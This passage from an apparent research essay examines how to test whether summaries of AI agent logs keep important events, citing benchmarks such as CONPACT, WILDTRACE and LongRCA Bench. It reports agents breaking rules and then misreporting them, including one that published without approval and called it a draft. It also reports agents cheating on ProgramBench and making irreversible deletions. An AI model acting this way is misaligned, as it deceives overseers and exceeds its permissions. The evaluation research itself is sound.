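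*CompAct-Bench* tests a summary by having an agent finish the task from it. It uses 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts: 79 web searches, 96 programming tasks and 25 office tasks. The researchers cut one successful run of each task after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps, and the model under test compressed everything before the cut to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary, with the files as they were at the cut and only as many actions as the successful run had left.

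Twelve models wrote summaries, and the agent completed 56.7% of the tasks on average. The best result was 68.5%, with summaries by Claude Opus 5, and the worst was 46.0%. Some failures may come from the limit on actions, since a different successful attempt at the same task could have taken longer.

The point at which compaction happened had opposite effects on searches and programming. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the 12 models where the agent had a summary:

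| Point of compaction | Web search, with summary | Programming, with summary | Programming, saved files but no summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9 | 64.0 | 66.7 |
| 50% | 42.6 | 72.7 | 58.1 |
| 75% | 34.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 |

A programming agent can often continue without a summary because it can see much of its earlier work in the files, whereas a search agent's findings exist only in its context. Whether a summary needs to include an event therefore depends on where else the agent can find it. If the address of a new server is also in a settings file, leaving it out of the summary does little harm.

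Testers can't tell from a completed task which events the agent needed. To find out, they can compare how often the agent finishes with two summaries of equal length, one that includes the server's address and one that doesn't. Yao and colleagues made this kind of comparison with documents. Texts that included the evidence for a claim scored higher than texts with the same number of sentences that lacked it, by 50.0 points on one dataset and 17.8 on another.

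### What compaction prompts ask for

Developers mostly write compaction prompts to help the agent continue. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) compares 29 prompts from the official code or documentation of agent software, including OpenClaw, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Of the 29 prompts, 23 ask for facts such as results, and 20 ask for the task's goals or constraints, at least in a weak form. Decisions are requested by 18 and the remaining work by 17, with 21 asking for at least one of the two. The comparison has no category for broken rules or deleted data, so it can't show whether any prompt asks for them. It also excludes Claude Code, whose prompt is not public.

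Asking for next steps in a summary can introduce mistakes. Min and Chen examined 667 summaries produced with OpenClaw's prompt and found no source for 67.7% of the to-do items, either in the output of the agent's tools or in the previous summary. For exact identifiers, such as file names, the share was 3.4%. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent caused the failure by carrying out a specific entry in the summary. One user had asked the agent to send a friend the movie titles the friend had requested. The summary shortened this to sending the list of movies, and the agent sent every title.

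When the researchers removed the entries without a source, the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. This happened even though 90.6% of the removed entries were correct, compared with 92.2% of the entries with a source. A test that only checks for missing events would not detect the harm these entries did.

### What a person needs to know

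The agent in the migration example can finish the job without knowing that it disabled the check, so a test based on completed tasks would never count leaving this out of the summary as a mistake. But even though the new system works, the manager needs to know about the check to decide whether to accept the work, whether to repair the 300 records and whether to let the agent run unattended again.

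Successful runs often contain such events. In *BABA-Bench*, agents built on 14 models reached all the required outcomes in 921 runs. They broke a procedural rule in 254 of these (28%), which a score based on outcomes alone would still count as successes. In 164 of the 254, the agent lacked a permission it needed. Claude Opus 5 reached all the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, and in 52.5% of its runs it did so without breaking a rule.

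Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, went further and made success depend on breaking a rule. In each of their 97 workplace scenarios, the agent could complete the task only by doing something forbidden, such as making a payment that lacked a second signature. A model then sorted the agents' final reports from 178 runs in which they broke the rule:

| How the final report treated the violation | Reports |
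|---|---|
| Claimed that the agent had followed the rule | 60 |
| Described the action without calling it a violation | 49 |
| Disclosed the violation and justified it | 43 |
| Disclosed the violation | 24 |
| Left it out | 2 |

One agent published a status update without the required approval, notifying 6,412 email subscribers, and then reported that the update was still a draft. All the models were open, and the sample includes only cases in which the agent broke the rule when told to keep going until the task was done, but not without that instruction. The figures therefore don't estimate how often agents misreport violations. They do show that a grader has to check more than whether the report mentions the action, because a report that lists a payment but not the missing signature leaves out what the manager needs to know.

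The share of all actions that a summary mentions is a poor measure of its quality, whether the summary is for a person or an agent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the final reports from thousands of real programming sessions with the record of what the agents did. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and this share was no different in sessions where the user later had to correct the agent.

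Probably no developer wants to read about most of the missing actions. Of the 355,942 actions in the collection, only 1,148 (0.3%) matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Mentioning all of these commands instead of none would hardly change the share of actions that reports cover.

A test therefore needs to specify who the summary is for. The same log can have one list of expected events for the agent, which includes the server's address, and another for the manager, which includes the disabled check and the deleted folder. The request to the summarizer should also identify the reader, or the model may lose points for a summary that would suit a different reader.

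### Naming the events in the request

Testers can avoid most disagreement about which events are important by telling the model to report any rule the agent broke, any data it deleted and any check it disabled. This may also be good practice, since adding one sentence about lasting constraints greatly improved retention on CONPACT's chat logs. But the test then measures whether the model can find events that fit a description, as the needle test does, and no longer whether it can decide which events belong in the summary.

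A specific request can also lead a model to omit events outside that request, as happened when models wrote summaries for one question and did badly on the others. To detect this, testers can plant a few events outside the requested categories. For example, if the request covers only broken rules, deletions and disabled checks, they can include the failed backup and see whether the summary mentions it.

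Testers can also give the model both a general and a specific request for each log. If the disabled check appears only in response to the specific request, the model can find it but leaves it out of a general summary. If both summaries omit it, the model either overlooked the step or didn't recognize it as a disabled check. Asking the model which events are important is a poor substitute for this comparison. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o's importance ratings had a correlation of only 0.50 with what it kept in its summaries.

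## How well planted events stand in for events in real runs

A summarizer that reports 80% of the planted events in a test will report the same share of the real events in a company's logs only if planted events are as easy to report as real ones. Real events can differ from planted ones in style, in how often they come up again, in their links to other steps, in how soon their importance becomes clear, and in where they occur in the log. Some of these differences make a planted test too easy, and others make it too hard.

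### Style

A planted event is usually clearer than a real one, which makes the test too easy. Testers already interpret the event when they write something like "The agent disables the check on 300 records". In a real log, the same event may be one option in a long command, followed by pages of output about something else, and the summarizer has to know what the option does. The test is also too easy when a planted sentence stands out from the text around it, as the claim about pizza toppings did.

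In *WILDTRACE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly against inserted evidence. They list four cues that an insertion can leave: its position, the words it shares with the question, the density of the evidence, and a style that doesn't match its surroundings. These cues need not exist when the document's own author wrote the relevant passages, so their July 2026 benchmark consists of 481 questions about 214 existing documents, mainly technical incident reports and little-known novels. The researchers first looked for passages in each document that belonged together, then wrote a question that required all of them.

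One question about a novel of about 950,000 tokens requires the model to compare two episodes in which missing letters or messages make an innocent person look guilty. The evidence for the first is about 9% of the way through the book, where an aunt burns the letters that would have explained a young man's departure. The evidence for the second is between 80% and 82%, where a marriage certificate clears a woman whose husband's letters had never reached her. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.7 out of 100 on this question. GPT-5.1 recovered parts of the burned-letters episode but missed most of the other, and scored 45.7.

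Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 18 systems tested, earned 75.3% of the available credit, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 72.6% and GPT-5.5 with 71.0%. These scores are well below the near-perfect ones that models get on needle tests, but they don't show how much easier inserted evidence is to find, because the researchers didn't ask the same questions about inserted passages. They also filtered out easy questions, keeping 13.7% of 3,506 candidates after rejecting any that models could answer without the document or from a single passage, among other checks. The scores also depend on reasoning as well as finding the evidence. The average system earned 70% when several conditions pointed to one answer, but 49% when it had to work out what would have happened if an event had gone differently.

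WILDTRACE also tests answers to questions rather than summaries, so a high score wouldn't show that a model's summary of an incident report would mention the missed safety check. Testers could adapt the benchmark by having a model summarize each document before seeing the question, then checking the summary against the facts the grading rubric requires.

### Repetition and links to other steps

When testers insert an instruction into a finished log, the agent doesn't respond to it or mention it in its later plans, and may even do the opposite, because it never received the instruction. In a real run, the agent reads the instruction and often refers back to it.

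Wang and colleagues built the second part of CONPACT, the test suite for lost instructions, from 126 instructions that people had written in GitHub issues, which are requests to fix or change software. They paired each instruction with the log of a coding agent that had worked on the issue with the instruction in its context from the start. The logs average about 104,000 tokens and contain a single user message, so every instruction comes at the beginning.

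Recent-5, which keeps only the last five turns, retained 17.5% of these natural instructions but at most 0.4% of the planted ones in the first message. Recent-5 doesn't use a language model, so better judgment can't explain the difference. An instruction from the first message can be in the last five turns only if a later turn repeats it, and Wang and colleagues saw agents restating instructions as they worked. Planting an instruction in a finished log leaves out these repeats, which makes the test too hard.

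SummHay is too easy to stand in for a log, because its insights recur across documents, while a disabled check may appear in a log only once.

Errors in real runs also tend to come in clusters. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, annotators marked the first mistake of each faulty run and, for the software engineering and computer-use runs, also marked every step as correct or incorrect. In software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. This doesn't prove that one mistake caused the next, since a difficult stretch of a task can produce several in a row.

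A cluster of errors gives the summarizer several chances to notice that something went wrong, while an isolated planted error gives it only one. A test with isolated errors therefore makes noticing a problem too hard. But a cluster also makes it harder to tell which error led to the others, so the same test is too easy if the summary has to identify the original error.

Later steps in a real run can also mislead a summarizer. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model study 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but an agent acted on that evidence in only 7 of the 68. In one run, an agent whose job was to verify the results noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified. A summarizer that trusted the agents' conclusions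 would repeat the mistake. If testers plant an error that no later step wrongly confirms, their test is easier than summarizing such a run.

### Importance that shows only later

Most planted events look important on their own. Anyone who reads that an agent disabled a check can see the summary should mention it. Many real errors look like ordinary steps when they happen, so tests with obvious events are too easy.

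For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs and had people mark the step that introduced the decisive error. In one run, a team of agents planned a trip, and at step 73 one of them began recording nightly hotel prices as if they covered two nights. The agents later corrected a separate mistake in the budget for food and activities but left the hotel total unchanged. A reader would not recognize the error at step 73 without knowing that the hotel prices were per night. At least 48 more steps followed the decisive error in half of the runs, and more than 100 followed it in 28.4% of them.

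The end of a run may not reveal the problem either. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, 84.1% of the failed programming and computer-use runs ended with a step that looked correct by itself.

Models struggle to locate such errors even when told to look for them. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Zhang and colleagues' method picked the exact step in 24.1% of their runs, compared with 2.8% to 13.2% for five earlier methods. These figures understate how often a summary could usefully mention the error, because a manager doesn't need the exact step. On the software runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, GPT-5.5 named the exact step of the first mistake 21.9% of the time, but came within three steps of it 48.7% of the time. People also disagree about where errors occur. When two annotators for LongRCA Bench marked the same run, they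 chose the same step in 40.3% of cases.

Testers can plant events whose importance is clear only when the reader connects two steps. In the migration log, step 40 could record that the old customer table has 41,200 rows, and step 95 could record that the new one has 40,900. Each line looks routine, but together they show that 300 records are missing. The summary would get credit for reporting the missing records, but not for merely repeating the row counts.

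### Three retention figures

Results on instructions show that planted items are difficult to compare with real ones. In CONPACT, compaction kept 17% of the planted instructions on average, and no method kept more than 28.6% of the natural ones. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues reported in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (October 2026) that compaction kept 81% of the instructions in real programming sessions.

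They sampled 44 sessions with at least one compaction from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between programmers and coding agents. A language model extracted 269 instructions that users had given before the compaction, and a judge model then decided whether the next summary preserved each one.

| | Planted (CONPACT) | Natural (CONPACT) | Natural (SWE-chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 17% on average | At most 28.6% | 81% overall |
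| Instructions | 15, each placed in many logs | 126 | 269 |
| How researchers got them | Wrote them | Keyword search, models and a manual check | Extraction by a model |
| Position | First user message | First user message | Anywhere before the compaction |
| Type of log | Chats, tool use and web research | Coding agents, one user message | Programmers steering a coding agent |

CONPACT offers little evidence that natural instructions are easier to keep than planted ones, apart from the effect of repetition on Recent-5. The table's 17% for planted instructions and 28.6% for natural ones are not directly comparable, because the first is an average over all the methods and the second is the best result of any method. The best open model kept 36.3% of the planted instructions in the tool-use logs and 19.6% in the research logs, and the best result for natural instructions falls between those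 two.

The summarizers also differed. CONPACT used open models and GPT-5.4-mini, whose results alone ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the log and the prompt. The SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code, which has its own models and compaction prompt. This difference could fully explain a gap between 17% and 81%.

The three sets also contain different kinds of instructions. CONPACT's planted items are all side constraints, so none describes the task itself. The largest category in SWE-chat (35.7%) is feature requirements, which describe what the agent should build. Compaction dropped only 6.2% of these, compared with 35.9% of process instructions, which concern how to work, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, which put something off limits. Without feature requirements, retention in SWE-chat falls from 81% to about 74%. For process instructions alone, it is 64%. The type of instruction therefore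 accounts for part of the gap, but far from all of it.

The way researchers extract natural instructions affects which ones they test. Wang and colleagues first searched the GitHub issues for phrases such as "do not", "must not" and "if possible". Of the 126 instructions that remained after further checks, 89 came from paragraphs with a simple negation such as "don't" or "never". A keyword search can miss an instruction such as "run the tests after every change". Salle and colleagues avoided keywords by having a model read the sessions. But a model probably finds plainly worded instructions most easily, and a summarizer probably keeps the same ones most easily, so summaries may have dropped the instructions the model missed more often than the 19% measured for those it found. The measured share of dropped instructions rose to 24.5% when the researchers used a judge from a different model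 family.

The position of the instructions in the log could also favor SWE-chat. Users gave those instructions at any point before the compaction, and most of CONPACT's methods kept an instruction more often when it came later in the log.

For a fair comparison, testers could insert CONPACT's instructions into the SWE-chat sessions where users gave their own, then run the same summarizer on both and grade the results with the same judge. The two studies already agree on which instructions are most likely to be lost. In CONPACT, instructions about how the agent should reach its answer had the lowest retention of the five categories with every compaction method. So a planted test may rank types of instruction correctly even if its overall percentage doesn't apply to real sessions.

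### Rules lost over many compactions

CONPACT compacts each log once, but a long run may go through dozens of compactions. Salle and colleagues measured the effects of repeated compaction using ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The first message gives the agent three rules against cheating: it must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The researchers used two tasks, both rebuilding a file manager, and had Claude Sonnet 5 check each summary for the rules.

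The first summary of a run left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each new summary starts from the previous one, so a rule left out of one summary does not return in later ones. The agent software's prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, which omitted all three rules in 80% of its summaries.

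The rise over the course of a run may be partly an artifact. Few runs lasted for thirty compactions, and models compacted at different rates, so the later averages come from a different mix of runs than the first. If the models that compact most often also lose the most rules, the average would rise even if no single model got worse. Still, a test with only one compaction is probably too easy to stand in for a run with many.

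The lost rules hardly affected the benchmark's results. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction happened at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Salle and colleagues explain that benchmarks of this kind suit compaction because the goal is fixed and the agent can reread its own files to check its progress. A rule against using the internet, however, exists only in the context.

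Some agents did cheat, but they started before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules can't have led them to start. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead lead to the loss of the rules, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to restate it in its summary. Tests that insert an instruction into somebody else's log can't detect this, because the summarizer didn't take the actions in the log. To capture it, testers have to plant the instruction before the run begins, as ProgramBench in effect does. They then know the exact wording, and the agent really works under the rule, but they can't control the rest of the log, which will differ from run to run.

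### Where real errors begin

A planted test can place events at the start, middle and end in equal numbers, but real errors are not spread so evenly. LongRCA Bench gives the average position of the decisive error in failed runs on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Failed runs | Average steps | Average position of the decisive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Repairing software | 128 | 287 | 25.0% |
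| Terminal-Bench 2 | Working in a command line | 42 | 272 | 26.3% |
| VitaBench | Using tools to provide services | 108 | 55 | 44.5% |
| WebArena Verified | Using websites | 177 | 59 | 54.3% |
| TravelPlanner | Planning trips | 685 | 166 | 59.7% |

On the two programming benchmarks, the decisive error came on average about a quarter of the way through a run, while on TravelPlanner it came well past the halfway point. A summarizer that neglects the beginning of a log would therefore do more harm with programming logs than with travel-planning logs.

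Other collections give different answers, partly because they define the error differently. Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for the earliest fault that contributed to the failure. The median fault came 18% of the way into the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 88 runs, they could compare the earliest fault with a step that people had marked as decisive. The fault came before that step in 37 of them, often because the plan already contained the wrong assumption that the agent later acted on. A model did all the labeling in this study, and many of the runs had only about ten steps. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* covers 2,790 research runs, and the first errors in the failed runs were concentrated near the beginning and the end.

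Where key events occur also depends on which events the manager cares about. An audit in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found 65 unsafe actions, mostly destructive operations on files or data, and three quarters of them were irreversible. Many happened late in a long run, when the agent was clearing space to continue. A test based on where failures begin would give too little weight to the late part of the log, where such deletions often occur.

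Most of these positions come from failed runs, but successful runs contain errors too. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* found at least one error in 36.9% of the runs that reached the right answer. Testers who use the log of a successful run as filler may therefore plant their event next to a real mistake that competes with it for space in the summary.

Real runs also often contain more than one fault. In 34 of the 95 runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, a second fault contributed to the failure. In 26 of these, the second fault was independent of the first. In the other 8, it came from the software around the agents, for example when a content filter ended the run and the software printed an answer that no agent had written. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found that trouble built up gradually in about 43% of failed runs, with no single turning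 point. It also found that mistakes that did not follow from earlier ones made up 58% of all mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third.

A test with one planted error per log can't show how a summarizer handles runs with several faults. The summary may leave out a second, independent fault or describe it as a consequence of the first. Testers can measure this with four versions of the same log, containing, for example, a disabled check, a failed backup, both or neither. If summaries mention the backup 70% of the time when it is the only fault and 40% of the time when the check is also disabled, a test with single faults overstates coverage for runs with several.

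### Reweighting by position

If testers know where real events tend to fall, they can correct the average coverage for position. They multiply the coverage at each position by the share of real events that occur there, and add up the results:

Expected coverage = (share at the start × coverage at the start) + (share in the middle × coverage in the middle) + (share at the end × coverage at the end)

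Suppose a summarizer reports 90% of the planted events in the first third of the log, 60% in the middle third and 90% in the last, for an unweighted average of 80%. If 20% of real events fall in the first third, 60% in the middle and 20% in the last, the expected coverage of real events is 18% + 36% + 18% = 72%. If the shares are instead 40%, 20% and 40%, it is 84%.

To set the shares, testers need to count the real events in each third of a run, because an average position, like those in LongRCA Bench, is not enough. Real events could have an average position of 50% because they all fall in the middle third, which would give an expected coverage of 0.60, or because half fall at each end, which would give 0.90. Testers can count the events from the labels that Zhang and colleagues released for each run, but these labels are uncertain. In 38.1% of the cases where two people marked the same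 run, their chosen steps were more than 20 apart, and a third of an average run in that collection is only 52 steps long.

Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to correct for the mix of tasks. They made a smaller version of their benchmark with 40 runs from each of the five sources, although TravelPlanner supplies 60% of the full set. Their method found the exact step in 27.0% of the runs in the smaller version. Weighting each source by its share of the full set lowered this to 24.7%, close to the 24.1% measured on all 1,140 runs. For a simpler method that repeatedly splits the log in half, the weighted figure was 7.7%, compared with 3.4% on the full set. Weighting can correct for the mix of sources, but not for the noise in a sample of 40 runs per source.

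Reweighting can also make a result less precise, because the weighted result may depend mainly on the events at one position. In the example with shares of 20%, 60% and 20%, suppose testers planted 100 independent events in each third. The margin of error is about 4 points for the plain average and 6 points for the weighted one. If they instead plant the same total as 60, 180 and 60 events to match the shares, the margin falls to about 5 points.

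The correction accounts only for position. It assumes that within each third, the summarizer reports real events as often as planted ones, which may not hold because the two differ in style, repetition and importance. Testers can apply the same formula to other properties, such as the type of event, if they know how common each type is in real logs. But three positions and four types make twelve combinations, each of which needs enough planted events to give a reliable score.

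### Estimating events that nobody has listed

Software testers can use a method called error seeding to estimate how many faults they have missed in a program. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed it in the early 1970s. Someone adds known faults to the program, and testers who haven't been told about them look for faults as usual. The share of the added faults they find is an estimate of the share of the real faults they find. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by releasing tagged fish and counting how many turn up in the next catch.

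The manager could use this method on real logs. Suppose testers plant 20 events in her company's logs, and the summaries report 14 of them along with 7 real events. Then

Total real events ≈ real events reported ÷ share of planted events reported = 7 ÷ 0.7 = 10

The summaries have probably missed about three real events. Someone can make this estimate just by checking that the seven reported events really happened, without reading the logs in full. The check takes little time if the summaries cite the right steps.

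This result assumes that the summaries catch planted and real events equally often. If they catch real events half as often, they report only 35% of the real events. The total is then 7 ÷ 0.35 = 20, and the summaries have missed 13 real events rather than 3. The estimate is also subject to chance. With 14 of 20 planted events reported, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 86%, which puts the total between 8 and 15 even if the assumption holds.

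A one-page summary has limited space, so 20 planted events in one log would push out some of the real events that the testers want to count. The testers can avoid this by planting one event in each of 20 logs. The estimate also leaves out any kind of event that the summarizer never reports. If the summarizer always ignores missing approvals, no number of planted backup failures will reveal this, so the planted events have to include every type that the manager wants to hear about.

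Researchers in software testing have since checked whether artificial faults behave like real ones. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared real faults with faults added by hand and with mutants, which are small changes that software makes to a program automatically. Mutants were about as easy to detect as real faults, but faults added by hand seemed harder to detect. If so, error seeding with such faults overestimates the number of real faults. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) studied 357 real faults in five programs. Test sets that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, but 27% of the real faults had no counterpart among the common types of mutants.

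These results don't show how planted events in logs compare with real ones, and the evidence from agents is mixed. Repetition in real runs makes instructions easier to keep, while errors that look routine at the time are harder to report than an obvious planted event. Testers have to measure the difference in their own logs, for example by having people read a few logs in full and list the real events. If the summaries report 35% of the listed events and 70% of the planted ones, they report real events half as often.

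After that, testers could use a planted test alone to predict how many real events each new summarizer will report. If a new model reports 90% of the planted events, they would expect it to report about 45% of the real ones. The prediction is reliable only if the ratio between these two rates stays the same from one model to the next, and a better model may well improve more on one kind of event than on the other. No published study of summaries appears to have tested whether the ratio stays the same, so testers should repeat the full reading of a few logs whenever the summarizer changes substantially.
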